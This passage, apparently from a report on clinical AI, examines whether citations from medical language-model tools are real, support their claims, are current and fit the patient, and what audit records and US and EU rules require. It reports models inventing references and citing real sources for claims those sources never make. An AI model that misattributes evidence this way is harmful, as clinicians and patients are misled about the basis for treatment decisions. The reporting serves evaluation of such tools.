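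Better knowledge of the literature can make this worse. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with 93 questions about retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times, and DeepSeek did so once. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying which article a question came from, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect a failure to find the papers more than caution about them.

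Developers can screen out retracted articles before they reach the prompt by checking each DOI against a list of retractions, and they can remove superseded editions of a guideline in a similar way. These checks catch only documents that someone has already marked as withdrawn or replaced. They also do not stop the model from repeating a retracted finding it learned in training.

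## What citations and quotations establish

A citation justifies a recommended treatment only if the source exists, the reader can find the cited passage, the passage supports the claim, the source is sound and current, and the source applies to the patient. These conditions are separate, so even if developers remove retracted articles and superseded guidelines from a collection, a model can still cite a sound document for something it does not contain.

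### One citation and five questions

Suppose a model gives Mrs. N.'s oncologist this answer:

> Offer drug C, 300 milligrams daily (guideline G, 2023 edition, section 4.1).

| Question | Result for this citation |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes. The 2023 edition is a real document. |
| Can the reader find the passage? | Yes. It is the first sentence of section 4.1. |
| Does it support the claim? | Yes. It recommends drug C at this dose. |
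| Is the source sound and current? | No. The 2026 edition recommends drug A instead. |
| Does it apply to this patient? | No. Section 4.1 covers filtration rates of 60 or more, and Mrs. N.'s is 40. |

A reader can detect the two failures only with information from outside the cited sentence: that a newer edition exists, what the section covers, and Mrs. N.'s kidney function. A program that compares each claim only with its cited sentence would miss both.

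*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. It argues that an ordinary list of references often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that.

### Whether the source exists and can be found

Recent models still invent references, but errors in the details of real ones are now more common. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders each questioned the model on 70 recommendations from American orthopedic guidelines and checked the 2,736 references it gave. About 7% were invented, and 49% were correct in every detail. Of the 350 answers, 28 had an error-free reference list. The most common error, found in 37% of references, was a wrong PubMed identifier, the number used to find an article's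 record in the database.

Newer models with web search also produce faulty references. Shin and colleagues had three of them write 270 review articles on cardiology and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references had problems, compared with 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reviews averaged about 30 references, so if the three models' lists were similar in length, a typical review had three or four faulty references from GPT-5.5 and about nine from Claude or Gemini.

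Only 0.6% of the errors were inventions, while in 77% the identifier was valid but belonged to a different article. Yesil Science describes the problem as "real papers cited for claims they never actually made", but a check against PubMed records does not measure whether an article supports the claim. The article may support it even if the reference has the right title and the wrong identifier, and may not support it even if the reference is flawless.

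PubMed identifiers are a weak point for language models because an article's subject does not predict its number. Most numbers in the range PubMed has used belong to an article, so a wrong digit usually produces a working link to the wrong paper. Software that checks only whether the link opens will miss the error, but comparing the title in the reference list with the title in the database would catch it.

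Shin and colleagues also tested a checker that uses a language model to verify references in several steps. On 270 references that experts had already judged, it caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones. Its specificity of 98.6% implies about three false alarms. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a comparison of six medical AI research systems, reports that automated checking and repair raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9.

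The length of the reference list also matters. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports no invented references when the tools listed up to ten cardiology articles. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh entry. Nine of the ten were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles.

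A product can avoid most of these errors by copying each reference from a database record instead of having the model generate it. This may be why OpenEvidence rarely cites sources that don't exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it produced. They confirmed no fabrications and found three attribution errors. But they did not test whether the references supported the answers, and few clinicians would have time to check this, since answers averaged 33 citations each.

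A reference can also be too vague to follow. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of advice on surgery for a birth defect of the penis, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 references were invented, but 34 mentioned a guideline without the details needed to find it.

### Measuring whether the source supports the claim

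The standard method for measuring citation support is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used to test seven models. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), describes the procedure in detail:

1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page.
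2. The model under test answers it and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements, and software downloads the cited pages.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every cited page and decides whether the page supports it.

Two scores follow from these judgments:

statement support = statements that at least one source supports / all statements

response support = answers in which every statement has support / all answers

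Imagine an answer about Mrs. N. with four statements and three sources, which makes 12 pairs to judge.

| Statement | Attached source | Does the attached source support it? | Does any cited source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients lived longer with drug A than with drug C | Trial T | Yes | Yes |
| Guideline G recommends drug A after drug B | Guideline G, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Halve the dose if the filtration rate is below 45 | Guideline G, 2026 | No | Yes, the safety notice |
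| Test her kidney function every month | Safety notice, 2026 | No | No |

SourceCheckup would report 75% statement support and count the answer as not fully supported. The figure would be 50% if each statement needed support from its own footnote. Wu and colleagues chose the more lenient rule because some models put all their links at the end of a paragraph, making it hard to match links to statements. The stricter figure is more relevant to an oncologist who follows the footnote about the dose and finds a guideline that recommends twice as much.

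Other researchers measure citation recall, the share of statements that have a supporting citation, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. *MedCite* (2025), a method for generating medical citations, reports improvements in both. Using both measures discourages padding, because a model that cites ten loosely related articles for every statement may have high recall but will have low precision.

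The 2025 study covered 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the statements. Even with web search, GPT-4o left about 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its answers had at least one such statement. The 2024 version, which tested five older models on 1,200 questions, gives a fuller breakdown:

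| Model | Working links | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links, but three in ten statements still had no support. Some lacked support because GPT-4 with search listed no sources in more than a fifth of its answers, although the prompt asked for them. If those answers were about as long as the others, roughly 87% of the statements in the remaining answers had support. Clinicians can see when a reference is missing, but they have to open a reference to learn that it does not support the claim.

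GPT-4 with search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, which explain medical topics to patients, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The forum questions were more open-ended and often required several sources. A question about the next treatment for a patient like Mrs. N. is probably more like the forum questions than like one that a single web page can answer.

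Using GPT-4 as the judge seems defensible. It agreed with the majority verdict of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs, while the doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that the judge had marked as unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with search, and confirmed 105 of those verdicts. An overly strict judge is therefore unlikely to explain the high rate of unsupported statements.

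Yes-or-no verdicts hide partial support. If a model claimed that drug A prolongs life in patients with weak kidneys, and cited a trial that showed the benefit but not in those patients specifically, the trial would support only part of the claim. The two reviewers in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* therefore used three grades: fully supported, partially supported and unsupported. They graded the quality of each source separately, so that a reputable publisher could not make up for a citation that did not support the claim.

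Human authors also cite sources that do not support their statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* reports error rates for statements in medical articles that cite other work. The rate was 21.5% in one group of studies and 12.7% in another, for which the reviewers had to estimate how many statements had been checked. About half of the errors in each group were major. About 13% of the statements in GPT-4's sourced answers were unsupported, which is in a similar range, although SourceCheckup was more lenient because it accepted support from any cited page.

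These models are long out of date, and the 2026 audits of ChatGPT-5, Claude and Gemini described above checked references rather than claims. However, the oncologist in the Brazilian breast cancer study found that answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash still cited real sources for claims those sources did not support. Some developers now check each claim before the clinician sees the answer, as in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*.

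An answer with a perfect support score could still be wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that a system could score perfectly by copying sentences from known sources, and those sources could include the 2023 edition of guideline G.

### Exact quotations

A verbatim quotation is easier to check than a paraphrase, because software can search for it in the source. Windisch, who also led the experiment with reversed trial results, tested this with other colleagues in *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026), using the eligibility criteria of 200 randomized cancer trials. They gave three models the title and abstract of each trial and asked whether it admitted patients with localized cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear".

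The models gave only this label in one condition and added a supporting quotation from the abstract in the other. A quotation counted as exact only if it appeared in the abstract as one continuous passage, ignoring differences in spacing. The researchers ran each condition three times. They then showed the labels and quotations, without the abstracts, to all three models and asked whether each quotation supported its label.

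| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, label and quotation | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Runs with a definite label, label only | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Runs with a definite label, label and quotation | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Runs with an exact quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Quotations that support the label, according to the judges | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |

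The accuracy figures apparently count "unclear" as an error, which would explain GPT-5.2's low scores. Asking for a quotation made all three models slightly less likely to give a definite label. Only Claude's loss of accuracy was too large to attribute to chance.

About 97% to 99% of the models' quotations matched the source exactly, but many of them did not establish the label. Gemini had the highest accuracy and the least supportive quotations, so its answers were often correct without a quotation that justified them.

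The task may partly explain this. The label "localized" also implies that patients with metastatic cancer could not enter, and one continuous quotation may not establish both points. Someone with the whole abstract might accept a quotation that looks insufficient by itself.

Checking whether quotations were exact did almost nothing to separate right labels from wrong ones. When Windisch and colleagues discarded inexact quotations, the models' F1 scores hardly changed. Discarding quotations that a judge had rejected helped Claude more, raising its F1 from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge, but it left fewer trials with a usable label.

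An exact and relevant quotation can also support a wrong answer if the source is incomplete. For seven of the trials, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full article showed that patients with localized disease could also enter, so a model that quoted the abstract exactly could still choose the wrong label.

Software can reliably check whether an identifier matches a title, whether a quotation appears in a document, and whether the source is listed as retracted or replaced by a newer edition. Judging whether the source supports a claim requires interpretation, which a language model can do with some errors. Judging whether it applies to a patient also requires the patient's record, and often a clinician who knows what the record leaves out.

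### Weak sources and sources that do not fit

The Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence shows how a product with real references can still give bad advice. Jessica Bergsbaken of the University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy and four colleagues tested it with questions about drug treatment. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence made mistakes in dosing a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. On a question about managing miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply.

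These findings are compatible with those of Lotan and colleagues, who checked that the references existed. The miscarriage answer failed on applicability, which no check of titles and identifiers would detect. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin health librarians' group, the paper combines a literature review with specific queries and focuses on errors in summarizing sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked. Selected queries can show that serious errors occur, but not how often a clinician will encounter them.

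Physicians' impressions are more favorable. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) describes a preprint, apparently the comparison by Feng and colleagues, in which physicians rated answers to more than 600 questions supplied by OpenEvidence. They scored OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including source quality and verifiability. Physicians can rate an answer's verifiability without opening its sources, so a high rating may mean only that the answer looks easy to check.

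In July 2026, before the school publicized the Wisconsin findings, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the quality of sources. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, explains that it automates an adapted version of GRADE, the method behind World Health Organization guidelines and Cochrane reviews. Under GRADE, experts rate the certainty of evidence from high to very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low, and experts then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates.

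OpenEvidence's automatic rating feature could be useful, because a long list of references gives a small observational study the same prominence as a large trial. Samuel Finlayson of OpenEvidence argues that expert teams do invaluable work but cannot cover every question that comes up in practice. He is right, but this also means that many questions will have no expert rating to compare with the automatic one. OpenEvidence could still test the feature on questions for which Cochrane reviewers have already graded the evidence.

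Even an accurate grade applies to the evidence, not to the model's description of it. Trial T would keep its rating if the answer reported its result backward, and the rating might then make the error more convincing. Under GRADE, experts lower the rating when the patients studied differ from the patients in question. But this would help Mrs. N. only if the software made that adjustment for her kidneys, as the compilers of her dossier did.

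The source's own references can also be unreliable. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes an audit of fabricated references in published papers. Review articles had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers, and publishers had not responded in 98.4% of the affected cases. A clinician who confirmed that a review supported a claim would still have to check the review's references to find any that were fabricated.

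### Citations attached after the answer

A cited document can support a claim without having influenced it. Suppose a system lets the model answer from memory, then searches for a document that matches each sentence and adds it as a footnote. Deleting that document from the collection would remove the footnote but leave the recommendation unchanged. A passage that is in the prompt before the model answers can at least influence the answer.

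A system that retrieves documents before answering and one that answers first and then searches for sources can produce identical text with identical footnotes. The order hardly matters to an oncologist checking a single claim, because a passage that recommends drug A does so regardless of when the software found it. But a search based on a finished answer tends to find documents that support it. If the model's answer named drug C, learned from the 2023 guideline in its training data, the software would search for drug C and probably return the 2023 edition.

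*Show Your Work* illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a model chose the label or the supporting quotation first. Models generate text in order, and the required format put the label before the quotation, so the written quotation could not have influenced the label. The model may still have used the same sentence in the abstract to choose the label. Gemini's labels were fairly stable across the three runs, but its quotations varied more than those of the other models, with an average word overlap of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. This could mean no single sentence determined the label, or several sentences in the abstract stated the same criterion.

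Web search does not guarantee that a chat assistant found its evidence before answering. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites Strauss and colleagues, who found that chat assistants often answered without opening any web page, or opened many pages and cited only a few. A reference list may therefore leave out pages that influenced the answer. It may also include references that the model generated from memory, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

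Some developers design systems to extract evidence before writing an answer. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DrugGPT, which divides the work among three models. One determines what knowledge a question requires, another extracts it from Drugs.com, PubMed and the UK National Health Service website, and the third writes the answer from the extracted evidence. On a test of drug interactions, DrugGPT was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Claude 3 Opus. The score does not show that the displayed evidence produced each answer, because the model that writes the answer can still draw on knowledge from its training.

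The removal and reversal tests described earlier also work on a single cited passage, but if the answer stays the same without that passage, it may depend on another passage in the prompt that states the same fact. Running these tests on a past recommendation requires the exact prompt and model version, so the system must have logged them at the time.

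## Records that let a recommendation be audited

Suppose Mrs. N. took drug A at 200 milligrams a day, twice the dose she should have had, and became seriously ill. Her hospital asks an auditor to find out how the system came to recommend that dose. The auditor can rerun the case and vary the evidence only if the system stored what it used at the time. Since then, the hospital has probably updated her chart and the document collection, and the vendor may have replaced the model.

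### What the record has to contain

A full record for a system that searches before it answers has eight parts. For each part, the table shows what an auditor could not find out if it were missing.

| Missing part | Question without an answer |
|---|---|
| Patient data | Was her filtration rate of 40 on file that day, or had nobody measured it? |
| Model version and settings | Does a rerun today test the same system? |
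| Prompt | What text did the model receive, and did it include an instruction to check kidney function? |
| Snapshot of the collection | Was the safety notice there to be found, or did someone add it a week later? |
| Search queries | Did the query mention her kidneys? |
| Passages with ranks | Did the notice just miss the cutoff, or did it rank far below it? |
| Answer | Did the system recommend 200 milligrams, or did someone enter the wrong dose? |
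| Clinician's action | Did the oncologist accept the recommendation, change it or never open it? |

Some parts of the record overlap, since the prompt normally contains the patient data and the passages the system selected. But an auditor can't tell from the prompt alone what the system left out. If the filtration rate is absent, the auditor needs the chart as it stood that day to tell whether the result was missing from the chart or a software fault left it out.

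The answers lead to different repairs. If the notice was not in the collection, the hospital has to update its documents more quickly. If the notice ranked 17th and the system gave the model only the first 16 passages, the search has to rank passages better. If the notice was in the prompt and the model still recommended 200 milligrams, better documents will not help.

Storing these records is feasible because a hospital can keep dated versions of its collection instead of copying the whole collection for every question. The model is harder to preserve, since a vendor can withdraw it and leave the hospital with only a version name. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep a copy.

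### Trial searches as readable queries

FD-SCoPE, the system in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, makes the search step easy to inspect. One test question asked which bladder cancer trials published in 2018 or later enrolled more than 500 patients. The system splits such a question into conditions, matches each condition to the values in its table of 159 trial records, and has a language model write a database query. In simplified form, the query would be:

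```
SELECT trial, enrollment FROM trials
WHERE cancer = 'bladder' AND year >= 2018 AND enrollment > 500
```

For every question, FD-SCoPE stores the conditions, the example queries it used, the final query and the results. A reviewer who found "year > 2018" in the final query would know that it had excluded trials from 2018. The similarity scores of a vector search don't show anything that specific. The same query on the same table also always returns the same trials.

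Some questions concern facts that the table does not state, such as the molecule a drug targets. For these, a query selects the trials, then the model proposes a rule for deriving the missing fact and may write a short program to apply it. The system accepts a new program if it agrees with the model's answers on at least 85% of up to six sample rows, which in practice means every row, because five out of six is only 83%. This check will catch a badly written program, but not a factual error that appears in both the program and the model's answers.

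FD-SCoPE completed all 140 tasks in a test that its developers generated from templates, while seven other methods completed 127 to 137. On 1,500 harder questions, its results exactly matched the reference only 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. Some of the reference queries may not have fitted their questions, but the results still show that a readable query can be wrong.

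FD-SCoPE's strongest result is that it missed few relevant trials. On questions that needed a derived fact, it found 99.3% of the relevant records, compared with 90.5% when the same model read the whole table and chose the trials itself. The developers consider this more important than the accuracy of the derived facts, and they are probably right, because a reader can check a wrong label against the entry beside it but has no way to notice a missing trial.

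Stored rules also make some failures traceable. The developers simulated expert corrections, which the system turned into rules for later questions. These rules raised its score on new questions from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, the system applied a rule it had learned for a neighboring group of drugs, and its score fell from 100% to 5.9%. Someone who reads the stored rules can find the one that caused the errors and withdraw it. No clinician used the system in the study, so it is unknown whether busy clinicians would inspect the rules.

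### Fixed rules after retrieval

The rule-based program that Ashrafi and colleagues built for OpenMTB-Audit checks a treatment that someone else has proposed. It extracts the facts from the case summary, retrieves the evidence on the drug and the mutation, and verifies that they match. It then looks for missing information, assigns one of the four verdicts, decides whether an oncologist must review the case, and writes a report.

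Because the same case always produces the same verdict, the researchers could switch off one rule at a time and measure the change in accuracy, a more exact breakdown than anyone can get of a language model's verdict. Removing the rule that calls for review when illness severely limits the patient's daily activities lowered accuracy on the 500 invented cases from 91.2% to 80.0%, a net loss of 56 correct verdicts. Removing only the check that the drug fits the mutation lowered accuracy to 55.2%.

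The rules also recognized partial support more often than the language models did. In 60 cases, the drug suited the mutation but the patient's condition called for caution, so the correct verdict was "partially supported". Each of the eight language-model setups missed this verdict in 50 to 60 of these cases, while the rules missed it in four. The comparison favors the rules because the researchers based the cases, the correct labels and the program on the same definitions. They had also refined the program using some of the cases that the two oncologists reviewed.

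A transparent rule can still be a bad one, but an auditor can find it, and a correction then applies to every later case. The program checks only the proposal, so it could reject drug C for Mrs. N. without showing why a language model had suggested it.

### A ledger of claims and evidence

*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain tumors in which several copies of a language model act as specialists, such as a radiologist and a pathologist. Each specialist submits single claims in a fixed format rather than conversing freely. Each claim includes the identifiers of the supporting evidence, the period for which the claim holds, a confidence level, any prerequisites, and any claims it conflicts with.

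The software links these entries in a ledger. In Mrs. N.'s case, the claim "halve the dose" would link to the safety notice and to her kidney test. A link would mark the 2026 edition of guideline G as the replacement for the 2023 edition. The conflict between 100 and 200 milligrams would remain visible until one claim replaced or qualified the other, or the system deferred the decision. The software also rejects circular support, in which a claim ends up as evidence for itself. This matters with several copies of one model, which can repeat each other's mistakes and appear to agree independently.

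On 360 test cases, the ledger seemed to help:

| Measure | With ledger | Without ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts' recommended actions (F1) | 0.772 | 0.733 |
| Recommendations linked to evidence | 92.7% | 84.1% |
| Agreement among the specialists without support | 2.5% | 7.9% |

These figures need caution because the paper gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same setup, the system without its final safety check. The F1 is 0.741 in one and 0.776 in the other, and the rate of harmful recommendations is 6.8% in one and 11.7% in the other. The appendix also contains leftover placeholder labels, which is another reason for caution.

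The design is still instructive. Each run records the state of the document collection, the random seed (a number that lets software repeat the same random choices), all messages, and every change to the ledger. It also stores hashes of the model and the prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint that shows whether a stored prompt has been altered. The team keeps the prompts too, because a lost prompt can't be recovered from its hash. The weak point is that the model fills in the ledger, so when it names the safety notice as evidence for a claim, that entry is as fallible as any other citation it generates.

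### A probability for every option

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system for emergency and intensive care. The system gives a model questions with fixed options, and the model returns a probability for each option instead of generating text. A separate program then applies simple rules, such as taking the most probable action or ordering a test if the probability that the test is needed is at least 0.5. The system logs each question, the patient information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule.

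One patient had abdominal pain shortly after gallbladder removal surgery. From the history alone, the model assigned a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, although the gallbladder had already been removed, and 0.05 to the true cause, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can use these probabilities to see the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

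Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions for 12 diseases, and it diagnosed 86.5% correctly. A system that works through generated text scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on its language model, so Decision2Care's more detailed record may come with lower accuracy than the best models achieve. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 for the text-based system, and all 546 cases cost $1.31. The low cost makes it practical for a reviewer to audit a recommendation by changing one result and running the case again.

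Four of the system's 269 confident diagnoses were wrong. In each of the four, its confidence rose sharply when it received one imaging report, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. The rise alone is weak evidence that the report caused the error, since almost any confident error will have some step at which confidence rose most. The researchers therefore reran the four cases without the report, and the system diagnosed three of them correctly.

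In the remaining case, the patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder). The system adopted that diagnosis without ordering the blood test for pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the enzyme result, the system kept the same diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough for the system to refer the case to a clinician.

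One of the other errors may not have been the system's fault. The scan was taken the day after gallbladder surgery and showed bleeding, which the system gave as the diagnosis. The reference answer was the inflammation that had led to the operation. An audit may therefore reveal errors in the answer key as well as in the system.

A fixed list of options keeps the model from inventing tests, but also from choosing any that the developers left out. An auditor therefore has to check the list as well as the probabilities.

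### What a complete log leaves unexplained

A complete log records what the model received and what it produced, but not why it recommended one option over another. The calculation involves a vast number of parameters, and storing every intermediate number would allow an exact replay but would not give a reason that a clinician could assess. Decision2Care's log, for example, shows that the chest scan raised the probability of a clot to 0.96, but not which words in the report did so. Asking the model for an explanation does not solve this problem, because, as Bao and colleagues point out, a written rationale may omit the findings that led to the decision.

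Rerunning the case shows whether the answer was typical. If Mrs. N.'s prompt produces 200 milligrams in all 20 reruns, the dose was not a fluke, and the cause probably lies in the supplied text or the model. If only a few reruns produce it, chance played a large part. Rare errors are hard to reproduce. An answer that appears with probability p has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of appearing at least once in n runs. If p is 5%, the chance is 64% in 20 runs, and the auditor needs 59 runs to reach 95%.

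A system can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. Bao and colleagues ran the text-based system five times on each case and looked at the 269 cases with the most consistent diagnoses. The system still made three to nine errors on these cases, depending on the language model.

Removing a source shows whether the answer depended on it. Among 37 patients with pancreatitis, Decision2Care's accuracy fell by 54 percentage points without the enzyme results and did not change when the researchers removed any other single source. This is good evidence that the enzyme results determined most of those diagnoses, but it does not show that the model weighed them as a doctor would.

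The log contains the actual reason only in the rule-based steps, because there the rule is the reason. Decision2Care's antibiotic order for a patient with appendicitis and a drug allergy comes close to this. The system chose ceftriaxone with another drug, and its allergy check flagged the choice. It then tried cefazolin, which the check also flagged, and ciprofloxacin, which passed. A reviewer can follow each rejection. But the check relies on a probability from the model, and the rule doesn't explain why that probability was high for ceftriaxone.

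Mrs. N.'s hospital could go further and turn the safety notice into a fixed rule that halves the dose when the filtration rate is below 45. It could not write a fixed rule for every judgment in cancer care, but dose limits are a sensible place to start.

### What the law asks for

American law mainly addresses what a clinician can review before acting. The independent-review criterion in FDA's final guidance of January 2026 comes from a statute, which also says that developers must not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software's recommendations. FDA can regulate software that fails this test as a device, but failing it does not make the software illegal.

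According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that developers disclose the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds to this list relevant information about the individual patient and anything else, known or unknown, that bears on the decision. For Mrs. N., that would include her filtration rate and trial T's exclusion of patients like her.

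The criterion does not mention storage, so a product could show all of this on the screen and delete it an hour later. A detailed log, meanwhile, may not satisfy the criterion. FDA considers both urgency and how far the software automates the decision, according to the National Law Review. Decision2Care answers an average of 233 questions per case, and a doctor treating a suspected lung clot has no time to read the answers. Its log is more useful for reviewing the case afterwards.

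Under separate American rules for certifying electronic health record software, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These include who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks, and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The requirement covers AI tools only when developers supply them as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a separate website that a doctor consults would fall outside it.

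This requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, announced a final rule on October 26, 2026. The rule eliminates these "model cards", as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC scaled back other parts of its plan, removing 14 of the program's 60 criteria instead of the proposed 34. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the main effective date as December 27, 60 days after publication on October 28. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the change to decision support under the main effective date, so the requirement apparently still applies in early December.

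The loss matters most to hospitals choosing a tool, because the attributes describe the tool in general. They never listed which passages a system gave the model for a particular patient, so Mrs. N.'s auditor could not have used them to find out what went wrong.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring an audit record. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment. This category covers much clinical decision support. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers must also write technical documentation on each system's design, data, testing and human oversight, and keep it for 10 years after the system goes on the market.

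The Act's logging duty does not expressly require medical software to record the prompt or the ranked passages. The Act lists minimum log contents for certain biometric identification systems, but not for medical software. Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. Six months may be too short if a patient complains a year later.

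These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original Act set August 2, 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

### What a list of references satisfies

Suppose the answer that recommended 200 milligrams correctly cited section 4.2 of the 2026 guideline. The citation would help meet FDA's criterion, because the oncologist could read the source. It would not be enough alone, because it does not show which patient data the software used or lacked.

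Even before 2025, the American certification rules required developers to provide a bibliographic citation for conventional decision support, along with the developer, the funding source and the release date, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A citation does not replace the other items, nor does it satisfy the European logging duty, because it is part of the output and not a record of events.

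The reference is part of the answer, which is one of the eight parts of the record. An auditor can use it to confirm that guideline G recommends 200 milligrams for most patients, but not to determine whether the search found the safety notice, whether the notice reached the model, or whether the oncologist read either document before prescribing.

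## What clinicians do with sourced answers

Whether sources make care safer depends on what clinicians do with them. A perfect record of what a system retrieved does not help Mrs. N. if her oncologist prescribes 200 milligrams without looking at the safety notice. Researchers have studied how clinicians use sources much less than they have studied the answers themselves.

### What clinicians ask

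The first large study of use appeared in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. A team led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analyzed about 271 million questions that American clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the data covered 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians. That averages about 285 questions per clinician. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and *OpenEvidence* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that 90% of users return the following month.

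Physicians asked about treatment (33.1% of questions) far more often than about diagnosis (13.9%), and clinical decisions of all kinds made up 51.9%, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions, so these shares are estimates. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam knowledge, so their reliability for choosing a treatment or a dose is largely unknown.

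Between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, were outside the clinician's own field. Emergency medicine had the highest share, which may partly reflect how questions were sorted, since an abnormal heart rhythm is routine for an emergency doctor but would probably count as cardiology. The figure is more worrying in other specialties. An oncologist who asks how poor kidney function affects a dose has good reason to want help but may not recognize a wrong answer. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, so many users also have limited experience for checking answers.

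Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal also has a tie to the company. Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine* reports that the JAMA Network supplies OpenEvidence with content from 13 journals under a multi-year agreement. Researchers could hardly have done the study without the company's data, and these ties give little reason to doubt the counts. But the study measured only use, not whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, and rapid growth in use is not evidence of either.

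In an accompanying editorial, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned that a citation does not validate an answer, because the tool may have misread the source or the finding may not apply to the patient.

### Whether clinicians open the sources

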